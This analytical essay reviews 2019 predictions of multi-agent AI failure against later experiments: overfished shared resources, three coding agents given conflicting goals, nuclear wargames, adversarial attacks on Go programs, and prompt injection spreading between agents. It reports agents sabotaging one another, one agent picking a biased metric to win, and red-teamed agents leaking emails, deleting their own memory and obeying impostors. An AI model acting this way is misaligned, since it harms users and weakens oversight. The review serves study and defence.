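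*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 framework, favours the other traditional explanation, that such failures come from agents each acting rationally for their own employer. It warns that if one agent holds back, others will quickly extract more. That may well happen between companies. But in the energy experiment, rational selfishness led to ruin only when players cared little about later rounds, and in GovSim, even a purely selfish agent loses if the fish stock collapses in the first month.

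Similarity explains the branch names and the collisions over coloured balls very well, because those tasks required agents to differ. It does not by itself explain the overfished lake, because five copies of an agent that each take 10 tons would fish sustainably. Something must first make an agent take too much, and the best candidate is poor foresight. When the models in GovSim were asked how much they would catch, without any group discussion, they gave a sustainable answer at most 30 percent of the time.

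Similarity between agents keeps their mistakes from cancelling out. If five agents each misjudge the right catch by about 3 tons and their errors are independent, some take too much and others too little, so the total is typically off by about 7 tons, compared with 15 if they all make the same error.

Similarity between agents can also make the remedy that Manheim's explanation suggests, letting them see everything, fail. If his three agents can all see that the total is 9 and the limit is 10, and they reason alike, each will decide to add the one remaining unit, bringing the total to 12.

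### Would different models do better?

Agents in the field will have more varied histories than agents in an experiment, and they won't all be Claude. Anthropic acknowledges this and expects them to vary more, though still much less than people in the same situation. This variation considerably weakens the branch-name example, because those agents had all started at the same time, and Yuan and colleagues found that a difference as small as A0 versus A1 can be enough to make agents act differently. It matters less for the job queue, where agents with different jobs would still all face the same full queue.

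Mixing models helps only if they make different mistakes. Yuan and colleagues cite three papers from 2025, including *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, as evidence that different LLMs produce strikingly similar outputs. Models from different companies also behaved alike in the shared-resource experiments. In 2024, models from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic and OpenAI all emptied GovSim's lake almost immediately, so a group with one model from each company would probably have done no better. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and xAI all began to overdraw the energy reserve at the same threshold.

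Some models did worse than others, however. On a scale where 0 means the reserve never closed below its most productive level, GPT scored 0.39 in the harshest condition and Grok scored 0.58. More reasoning cut Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.10 but did not help the other two. The pricing agents described earlier also differed greatly from one company to the next. Different models seem to make some of the same mistakes, such as confusing how much a resource holds with how much it can supply, but they do not behave alike in every way.

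### Is this what Christiano warned about?

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) argued that developers should take "sudden turns" by large groups of agents more seriously. Many agents share an environment, such as a company's code repository. If something in it makes one instance misbehave, it may do the same to all the others. Misbehaviour can also spread from agent to agent, as it did among OpenAI's test agents.

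Christiano's warning covers the outcome that worries Anderson, a large number of automated systems going wrong together, but the causes differ. In Christiano's cascade, one system's failure changes the conditions for the next, so separating the systems could stop it. Separation doesn't help when copies fail together because they meet the same situation, which can happen without any contact between them, as the branch names show. Christiano also supposed that some systems would want influence for its own sake and would stop cooperating once they could gain more from a catastrophe, but agents did not need such motives to flood a job queue.

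There may still have been a small cascade in the job queue, if agents asked more often because the system was already clogged, which would have clogged it further. Anthropic doesn't report the order of events, so this is a guess. The spread of misbehaviour among OpenAI's agents is closer to what Christiano described, but those agents were copying a way to cheat, and their developer could shut them down. So far, the experiments on shared resources only resemble what he warned about.

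### Verdict

The prediction of accidental steering held, but through a different mechanism. LLM agents do push shared resources past a limit and end up worse off, and in the energy experiment the trouble began where the threshold model predicts. But the agents could see the resource shrinking as they did this, and in GovSim they could also see each other's catches. Poor foresight, repeated by every copy of the model, fits the evidence better than an inability to see the resource or the other agents.

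The prediction was fairly safe, since overfishing is an old problem. It was perhaps less safe for LLMs, which might have used what they learned about overfishing in training to avoid it. The evidence is mixed for Manheim's riskier claim that more sophisticated agents would trigger more failures. The most capable models did best in GovSim, but *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models contributed less to a common good and more often refused to pay to punish those who did not contribute. The energy experiment and the newer GovSim runs don't settle the question, because they did not use the strongest models of 2026.

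The 2017 findings about scarcity held up, at least for overuse. In the energy experiment, the same agents with the same instructions were restrained when there was enough energy and greedy when there wasn't. Learning mattered less than it had for Perolat and colleagues and Leibo and colleagues, whose programs needed many games to become greedy. The weakest LLMs emptied the lake in the first month. Christiano's cascade has not yet been tested.

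Showing agents what the others are doing may not be enough to prevent overload. Numbering them and telling them to take turns would prevent many collisions. A quota enforced by the system would have protected the job queue even if the agents were selfish, identical or unable to see what the others were doing. But whoever sets the quota has to know the limit in advance, and as Manheim pointed out, people often discover the limit only when something breaks.

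## Agents given incompatible goals

Unlike the agents in the overloaded job queue, some agents are given instructions that cannot all be carried out, or believe that another agent is deliberately obstructing them. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers offered two explanations for such conflicts, wasteful competition and failed bargaining. They also studied whether programs could avoid these conflicts by reading each other's code.

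### Paying to win a resource instead of using it

In Manheim's model of coordination failure, agents with compatible goals and limited budgets share a fixed resource. Each agent bids for the resource, gets a share in proportion to its bid, and spends the rest of its budget on using that share. The bids only determine how the resource is divided, so the money spent on them produces nothing.

Suppose two agents have 10 coins each, and an agent's output is its share of the resource times the coins it has left:

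| Bids | First agent's output | Second agent's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | ½ × 9 = 4.5 | ½ × 9 = 4.5 | 9 |
| 3 and 1 | ¾ × 7 = 5.25 | ¼ × 9 = 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 and 3 | ½ × 7 = 3.5 | ½ × 7 = 3.5 | 7 |

The first agent gains by raising its bid, and the second then gains by matching it. They end up with the same shares as before but less output. Manheim's agents all want the total to be high, but they can still overbid if each watches its own output and doesn't expect the others to respond. His example is science, where researchers may value each other's projects and still spend so much effort competing for grants that everyone loses.

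An earlier draft of Manheim's list, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, includes a simpler case, in which both agents are "trying to do the same thing in conflicting ways". Citing Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, Manheim wrote that to avoid the resulting waste, people must anticipate or notice the conflict and have a reliable mechanism for settling it. He added that agents can exploit the mechanism too.

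### Why bargaining fails

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, focused more on agents whose goals really conflict, and drew partly on research into the causes of war. War harms both sides, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 10, and each would lose 2 by fighting, whoever wins. If both think their chances are even, each expects 5 − 2 = 3 from a fight, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 3. But if each side thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each expects 8 − 2 = 6, and no split of 10 gives both sides 6. Private information can sustain such a disagreement, because each side knows its own strength best and has a reason to exaggerate it.

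Bargaining can also fail when both sides have full information. A side that is growing stronger may be unable to convince its rival that it won't use that strength later, so the rival may prefer to fight now. Threats have a similar problem, because they work only if the other side believes them, and carrying one out usually hurts both sides.

Dafoe and colleagues named four abilities that would help AI systems cooperate: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. They warned that some of these abilities are closely related to coercion. An agent that can commit to keeping a promise, for example, can also commit to carrying out a threat.

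More intelligence may not be enough for agents to avoid conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could not have been sure of preventing the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both sides may prefer many different settlements to fighting, but they still have to pick the same one.

### Programs that read each other's code

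In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how programs could solve the commitment problem if each could read the other before acting. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 each.

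Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and get 3 each. A player who switches to a program that always defects gets 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. But any difference in the text, even an extra space, ends cooperation.

Later researchers replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. The program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two such programs meet, the reasoning seems circular, because each program's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both cooperate. The theorem guarantees that a statement has a proof if one can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true".

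Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, making the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so both programs find it, cooperate and get 3 each. Against a program that always defects, the search fails and the searching program defects too, getting 1 instead of 0. Andrew Critch, who later co-wrote ARCHES, proved in 2019 that this can work for programs with limited time to search.

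This was a result about what is possible, not a forecast that anyone would build such agents.

### Three agents and one codebase

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment that comes very close to Manheim's case of agents doing the same thing in conflicting ways. Behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment. Three copies of a Claude model each had their own machine, and a fourth machine held an application's Python backend. Anthropic told each agent to convert the backend to a different programming language and did not mention the other agents. It did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

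With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging them. They locked each other out, wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed on a way to end the conflict. Mythos 5 reached a truce in all but two or three of its runs (98 percent). Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

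The 98 percent figure describes only how the runs ended, so it makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs, one agent won by force and then undid its actions. Being more capable also made Mythos models faster at using force, and Anthropic notes that they often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict.

### How the fights started and stopped

When their work kept disappearing, these agents assumed hostility, though they could have guessed that somebody had given another agent a different instruction. Every measure they took to protect themselves gave the others more reason to assume hostility too.

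The agents also took their instructions too literally. Someone who asks for a backend in Rust presumably also wants it to work, and doesn't want an agent to attack a colleague's account to get it. Some agents recognized this. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the other two and noted that this could harm "real colleagues", but it weighed that risk against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable.

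Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did worst because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. That explanation fits what the agents wrote. It is still unproven, because Anthropic reports no comparison with agents that knew about each other from the start.

Truces began when agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than bad intentions. The agents then left apologies in files and notes attached to their code, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict, and asked for a human to step in.

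In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter themselves by agreeing to measure how well the application performed in each language and let the winner keep the codebase. The Rust agent, which had expected to win such a contest, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions.

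Anthropic scores this as a truce, the same as a run in which the agents stop and ask a human. The difference is large for the users, because two of the three instructions went unfulfilled as a result of a contest that no user had agreed to, decided by a measure that one agent had picked for its own benefit. Manheim had warned about this kind of exploitation.

### Dilemmas without a history

The codebase experiment used one situation and one company's models. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from several companies on 1,535 situations. GPT-5.1 turned entries from a database of AI risks into short stories, such as one about two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each story follows one of six standard two-player games. A model chose once for each side, without seeing the other choice, and succeeded if the two choices gave the highest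 combined payoff. On average, the models succeeded 61 percent of the time.

| Game | What makes it hard | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each side gains by defecting, whatever the other does | 47% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to agree but prefer different options | 47% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperating pays best but is risky if the other side doesn't | 57% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, and it is a disaster if neither does | 77% |
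| Coordination | The two sides only have to make the same choice | 80% |
| No conflict | Nothing, since this is a check | 100% |

Models varied widely around these averages. When each model played itself in the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98 percent of the time, DeepSeek V3.2 8 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. More capable models did not reliably do better. When two different models played each other, success was 6 points lower on average.

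Wording also mattered a great deal. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, success fell by 10.6 points. When they gave the models only the payoffs, without the stories, the models made the self-interested choice in about 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. The results with stories are probably a better guide to deployed agents, which rarely see a table of payoffs, but another writer's stories might have prompted more or less cooperation.

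Six of the models also played the games with an added prompt passage describing an arrangement between the two sides. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side raised success from 62 to about 93 percent. Contracts raised it by only 3 points and made results worse in Chicken. Crashes in that game, in which neither side gives way, rose from 6 percent to 38 percent with contracts and 26 percent with messages, because models that expected the other side to swerve often went straight.

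A selfish player who believes the other's promise to swerve does best by going straight. Both players got the same assurance, so both could reason this way and crash. A contract that bound both players would have prevented this, but these contracts existed only as text in a prompt.

### Simulated nuclear crises

International crises involve threats, bluffs and several rounds of moves, so they are closer to what Clifton had in mind. An early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), put five language models through simulated wargames. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

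In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a side's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

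Threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included both threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of actions.

Payne also found that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Opponents that had learned to predict restraint from GPT-5.2 predicted wrongly when it faced a deadline.

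The design of the games may explain much of this. Every game ended with a winner, either by knockout or on the final balance, so a concession brought a side closer to defeat. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a similar crisis in which the players set their own aims and could describe any move. The two sides avoided war, and did so again after one of them received extra tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then instructed that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis ended in nuclear strikes.

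They suggest that the game's objectives, rather than the models' disposition, cause escalation. They ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge that the free choice of moves might explain why their results differ from Payne's. But it cannot explain the change between the last two versions of their own experiment, which differed only in the objective.

Other studies confirm that the set-up matters:

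- Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put multiple-choice questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, though threats were much more common. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States. When a model answered the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time.
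- *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) has models choose the last move of a game in which only their side has nuclear weapons. Launching them wins the game, and retaliation is impossible. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.
- Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that language models sometimes act as referees as well as players, so that a referee's interpretation can itself cause escalation.

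GPT-5.2 was tested in both Payne's games and the multiple-choice test. Its rates in the two are not directly comparable, because a game offers many chances to use a weapon and a question offers only one. Even so, a fixed tendency to choose nuclear war would not explain both results well.

The objection therefore holds against treating Payne's percentages as forecasts of how an AI adviser would behave. It is weaker against the prediction that incompatible goals lead to conflict. League and Dawson produced their war by giving one side a goal that the other could not accept, and Anthropic produced its sabotage in much the same way, but users also routinely give agents objectives.

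### How well the bargaining theory fits

Private information did matter, since the coding agents fought while they didn't know each other's instructions and made peace after explaining them. In the theory, though, information stays private because each side gains by bluffing. The coding agents could mostly have avoided the fight by asking, and when they did explain themselves, the others believed them without proof.

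Payne's players behaved more like the parties in the theory. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually did more than it had announced. When an accident made one side's move more extreme, the other side could not tell that it was accidental. Some models planned to benefit from the misunderstanding by appearing more reckless than they were.

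The agents' inability to make commitments mattered less than both Clifton and Dafoe et al. had feared. The losers of the coding contest gave up the codebase, although Anthropic reports nothing that forced them to. The agents also chose one settlement out of many, which the Center on Long-Term Risk had considered difficult even for superintelligent agents. But these were copies of one model from one developer, working on somebody else's backend. Agents that represent rival companies, with real money at stake, may be less willing to concede.

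Dafoe and colleagues' emphasis on institutions seems to have held up better. The mediator was by far the most effective arrangement in GT-HarmBench, and asking a human was the most sensible truce in the codebase experiment. In both cases, the agents only had to accept an outsider's advice or decision, not become better at bargaining.

### Has reading code mattered?

No deployed LLM agents are known to have secured cooperation by proving things about each other's code. An LLM's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and nobody can use them to prove that the model will keep a promise. Companies also keep the weights of their best models secret. An agent's instructions are readable, but another agent cannot easily check that the instructions it is shown are the real ones, or that the model will follow them.

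The closest working technology is the blockchain contract, a program that people can read before they commit money to it. But the contract carries out fixed terms and does not read the other party's program to determine its actions.

Copies of one model come close to Tennenholtz's identical programs, but the similarity did not make them cooperate. The three coding agents fought even though they had the same weights and differed mainly in one instruction. DeepSeek V3.2 nearly always failed to cooperate with itself, but this is weaker evidence because the stories presented the other side as a rival state or company and gave the model no reason to think it was facing a copy.

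### Verdict

Manheim's prediction of coordination failure held. Coding agents that knew nothing of each other's plans spent their effort trying to control a codebase instead of converting it, in line with his model of wasteful bidding. It was a safe prediction, since people with conflicting instructions also get in each other's way. He was also right that noticing a conflict is only the first step towards ending it. When the agents noticed each other, things got worse until they understood why the others were there.

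Clifton and Dafoe et al. both warned of destructive conflict between agents. Such conflict did occur, but mainly because the agents mistook interference for hostility and followed their instructions too literally, rather than because they could not trust a settlement. The harder case, in which powerful agents bargain for owners with opposed interests, has so far been tested only in simulations, where the results depend heavily on the objectives and wording used.

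Hammond and colleagues later expected that conflict may get worse as AI systems improve. The newer Claude models provide some evidence against this, since they made peace far more often than the older ones. However, the newer models were also better at winning by force before they made peace.

Cooperation between programs that read each other's code has not been tested yet either. The mathematics is sound, but its central condition is that each program can predict what the other will do from the other's code, and LLM agents do not meet that condition.

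## Agents misled through what they read

An LLM agent cannot predict another agent by reading its code, so it depends on what it sees and what others tell it. In Manheim's last two failure modes, an opponent controls that information or the agent itself.

### False evidence, hidden evidence and changed goals

In input spoofing, an opponent adds false events to public data that the victim learns from. Manheim's examples include fake reviews, and traders who post orders they plan to cancel so that others react to demand that isn't there. Active input spoofing exploits a victim that chooses which data to collect. The opponent sets up a source that looks especially informative, such as a crowd of fake accounts, so that the victim will learn from it.

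In input filtering, the opponent hides true evidence, as traders do when they keep a sale off the public exchange. Manheim noted that this can work even when the opponent cannot fake data. Hiding evidence can also take less effort than faking it. Suppose a restaurant has five five-star reviews and five one-star reviews, for an average of 3. An opponent who hides four of the one-star reviews raises the average to 4.33 (26 ÷ 6). It would take 20 fake five-star reviews to reach the same average (130 ÷ 30).

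Goal co-option requires control of a system that the victim runs on or relies on. The opponent can change the victim's reward so that it pursues something else, intercept and alter its outputs, or tamper with the stored data and labels it uses. A slight change to the reward may have no obvious effect until deployment. Manheim thought insecure computers would be a tempting target because breaking into one might take much less effort than fooling the agent.

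Much of the research he cited was about corrupting what a system learns during training, but the period's best experiment on hostile agents did not interfere with the victim's training.

### Winning without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to beat simulated robots at simple sports. These victims had already learned to play well by practising against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as many. The new opponent could see how the victim acted but had no access to its neural network, and it earned a reward only by winning.

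In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. The specially trained blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually failed to reach the line. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues tested a "blindfolded" runner, which could not see where its opponent was:

| Blocker | Wins against a normal runner | Wins against a blindfolded runner |
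|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Trained against this runner | 86% | about 1% |

When blindfolded, the runner did worse against a normal blocker but became nearly unbeatable against the strange one. This means the strange blocker had been winning because of what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of games, so odd behaviour alone wasn't enough.

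The method worked less well in sumo, where a player that falls over loses at once. The trained opponent knelt in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 percent of games. Against two other victims, the kneeling opponent won only 62 and 45 percent of games, fewer than a normal opponent won.

The blocker really was lying on the floor, so the victim's evidence was true, but the victim misread a situation it had not encountered in training. This is closer to adversarial misalignment and is not input spoofing in the strict sense.

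Extra training against the strange blocker protected the runner from it. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack and found a new blocker that beat the retrained runner. They suggested that many rounds of such training might protect a victim against a range of opponents.

### The same weakness in superhuman Go programs

Much stronger players can also be vulnerable. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a similar attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker won 97.3 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to play better than any human. The attacker could still beat KataGo when KataGo used 10 million steps per move.

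The attacker plays poor Go by ordinary standards. It leads KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo misjudges how vulnerable the ring is until the attacker captures it. Amateurs can easily learn to avoid this trap. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to set it without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other programs with the same weakness, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

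Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and new attackers beat all of them.

KataGo's developer began using the first defence in December 2022, adding examples of the trap to the program's training. KataGo then stopped losing to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues retrained that attacker with 8 percent of the computing power used for the defence, and its win rate rose from 0 to 92 percent. Against the May 2024 version, the newest they tested, a retrained attacker still won 56 percent of games when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search. Another attacker exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

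The second defence was the repeated training that Gleave and colleagues had suggested. After nine rounds, the program rarely lost to the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the program's computing power, won 81 percent of games against it when the program used 512 steps of search. More search made that attacker less effective, but a different one won 42 percent of games even when the program used 65,536 steps.

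For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a different type of neural network, but it fell into the same trap. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program practises only against copies of itself and may never explore the positions it misjudges.

All these attackers needed a great many practice games against their victim, but someone who wants to mislead an LLM agent can often just write to it.

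### Text that is both evidence and command

Manheim treated deceiving a victim about the world and changing the victim's goals as separate attacks. With an LLM agent, a single email can do both. In this attack, called prompt injection, somebody places text where an agent will read it, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user.

An LLM agent processes instructions and data together. The program that runs it joins the developer's rules, the user's request, the agent's notes and the contents of any web page or email into one sequence of tokens, and the same neural network processes the whole sequence to produce the next step. Labels can mark where each part came from, and developers train models to give the user's instructions priority, but no mechanism guarantees that the model will do so. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues therefore call prompt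 injection a structural feature of these agents rather than a fixable bug.

Agents can't ignore every instruction they find in a document. A user who asks an agent to deal with the morning's email wants it to act on some of the requests in it, such as one to move a meeting. The agent has to judge which requests the user would approve of, and a cleverly written email can influence that judgement.

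A structural weakness can be more serious in some models than in others. In the Magentic market, some assistants were more vulnerable to disguised commands than others, depending on the model they ran on.

### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was the first paper to show that a hostile instruction could copy itself through a team of agents, although other researchers had already shown a similar "worm" spreading between different users' email assistants.

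In Lee and Tiwari's main experiment, one agent read an outside document containing a hostile instruction, and the other agents worked on its output in turn. The instruction told each agent to drop its task, do something harmful and pass the instruction on. When agents could see only what earlier agents had passed to them, a version that did not copy itself struggled to get past the second agent. The self-copying version got further, but succeeded about 20 percent less often than when all the agents shared a full record of the conversation.

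The attacks worked better on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. Of the attacks that failed, GPT-4o ignored 66 percent, while GPT-3.5 ignored only 9 percent and more often tried to obey but got the job wrong. GPT-4o was therefore better both at spotting attacks and at carrying out the ones it missed. This fits Manheim's forecast that more sophisticated agents would trigger more failures, although two models are not much evidence.

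Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. If each agent has one conversation per turn, the number infected can at most double each turn, so infecting everyone takes at least four turns in a town of 10 and six in a town of 50. It took 4.7 turns on average in the small town and about 10.7 in the large one. The infection spread this fast only if the message also manipulated how the agents ranked their memories. Without that, the number of infected agents quickly fell to zero.

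Lee and Tiwari found that labelling messages from other agents did not stop the spread on its own, and neither did any of the existing defences they tried. Combining labels with those defences worked well.

### Ideas that agents decide to pass on

A hostile message can also spread by persuading agents rather than hijacking them. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a language model write messages promoting a belief or action, measured how well each spread, and had the model rewrite the most successful over several generations. Like the opponents in Gleave and colleagues' work, these messages improved through trials against a fixed victim.

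Papadopoulos and colleagues had six agents share a coding project and instructed one to spread a belief. They counted another agent as infected only if it ended up promoting the belief in its own memory file. A love of whales spread easily, and a team running on Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned its coding tasks to plan software for translating whale calls. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on GPT-5.4 or the two Claude models tested. Both kinds of belief spread poorly when the first agent could contact only one other agent.

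A second experiment tested longer chains. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their memory of the conversation, so an idea could survive only in their files. Some messages asked the agents to do something, such as advertise a cryptocurrency. An agent that had copied such a message into its standing instructions infected 55 percent of the agents it met. It would need to meet only two others for the infection to grow, because 2 × 0.55 is more than one. An agent that had saved the message in an ordinary file infected 17 percent, so it would need to meet six others.

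Beliefs often changed as they spread. After several agents had passed it on, a message about American dominance had become a note about how much agents depend on Linux.

Papadopoulos and colleagues almost stopped the spread by adding a paragraph to the agents' instructions that warned them about ideas of this kind. The spread did not recover when the researchers evolved new messages against the warned agents. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted without a warning, but capability did not guarantee resistance, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the requests for action as the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

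No defence in Go has done as well against retrained attackers. But the comparison makes the warning look better than it should, because Papadopoulos and colleagues used a basic search for better messages and did not try to optimise it. They describe the threat as real but limited for now. They add that attackers seldom need to spread an idea among agents, since control of one agent on a shared machine already gives access to everything there.

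Anderson suggests another interpretation, that the ideas likely to spread in real groups are hard to simulate. That is worth taking seriously because OpenAI's test agents drew hundreds of their peers into an attack. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, add that when researchers give an agent a bad goal, it can pass that goal to later agents through its saved notes, without an outside attacker.

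### Six agents and twenty researchers

These experiments used simplified settings. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave six agents real email accounts and let 20 AI researchers spend two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, lasting memory and messaging services. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and shared a chat server with its owner and usually with other agents.

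Shapira and colleagues present eleven case studies, nearly all of them failures, and five more in which an attack or test did not go as they planned. Many of the failures happened because agents obeyed strangers. One agent gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher it did not work for. The same agent wiped its own email program to protect a stranger's secret, but the secret remained on the mail server. Another refused to reveal a social security number, then forwarded the entire email that contained it. Agents also started background programs that would never end. One kept giving in to a researcher's complaints about privacy until it agreed to leave its owner's server.

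Two cases come close to goal co-option. In the first, a researcher adopted the display name of an agent's owner. The agent noticed the impersonation in a channel where it had already dealt with that researcher. But in a new private channel, it accepted the researcher as its owner, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and reassigned administrative access.

In the second, an agent agreed to follow rules it had written with a researcher and kept on a web page. After the researcher edited the page, the agent removed people from the chat server and tried to make other agents shut down. It refused about half the time at first, but the researcher kept rewording the rules until it complied. This closely matches the attack Manheim had described, in which an opponent alters a victim's stored rules, except that the agent had agreed to keep its rules where the opponent could change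 them.

Seven of the eleven cases needed only one agent and a person. Four involved other agents:

- Two agents told to answer each other's messages kept the conversation going for about an hour before they stopped by themselves.
- One agent taught another how to download research papers, which was useful and not a failure.
- The agent with the editable rules shared them with a second agent, although nobody had asked it to.
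- An agent that believed an impostor sent a defamatory message about a fictional person to its whole mailing list and tried to post it where other agents would read it.

In the last two cases, a person misled one agent and the damage then spread. Only the long conversation required a second agent, and a researcher had set that up as well.

Contact between agents sometimes helped. One agent warned another that a researcher was probing them both, and the second promised to be more careful, though Shapira and colleagues found no record of the promise in its memory. In another case, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the email, but their check was worthless because they asked one of those accounts to confirm that it was genuine. Each agent also took the other's agreement as further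 proof.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues did not measure how often they do. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice to keep strangers from contacting an agent directly. The study is also not an independent check on the 2019 predictions, because Manheim co-wrote it.

### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network that only AI agents may join, seems well suited to studying how ideas spread among them. Shapira and colleagues report that 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks, while Papadopoulos and colleagues report that tens of thousands interacted at its peak. Both figures may be right, because registered accounts include inactive ones.

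Papadopoulos and colleagues examined activity on the site and found several attempts to start a self-spreading message, but no evidence that any had been very successful. Their own attempts in a small copy of the site they built also failed. Unrelated posts diluted the message, and agents trusted it less because it came from social media. The researchers got the message to spread moderately on one model, but only by combining it with an ordinary computer virus.

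Much else that people might conclude about agents from Moltbook depends on the posts themselves, which don't show whether an agent wrote them on its own initiative or because a person told it to. For example, the agent that had wiped its email program posted a proud account of doing so because its owner asked it to. Another agent then put it on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. Shapira and colleagues do not establish who was behind the list, so the exchange may not show agents policing one another.

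### One liar among four sources

In most of these cases, somebody gave the agent an instruction or request. Anthropic's August 2026 study instead tested whether false evidence alone would mislead Claude models. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable, but it could have worked this out because the scouts' reports overlapped and the liar would eventually contradict an honest scout.

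The models chose routes less accurately as the liar lied more often. Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 percent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent. Newer models generally came closer to what a listener with perfect information would have achieved.

The test was fairly easy in two respects. The liar lied at a fixed rate, so it could not win trust by being honest about small things and then lie about a large one, as a human fraudster might. The listener could also compare the liar with three honest sources, which an agent cannot do when it reads a single web page.

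### Verdict

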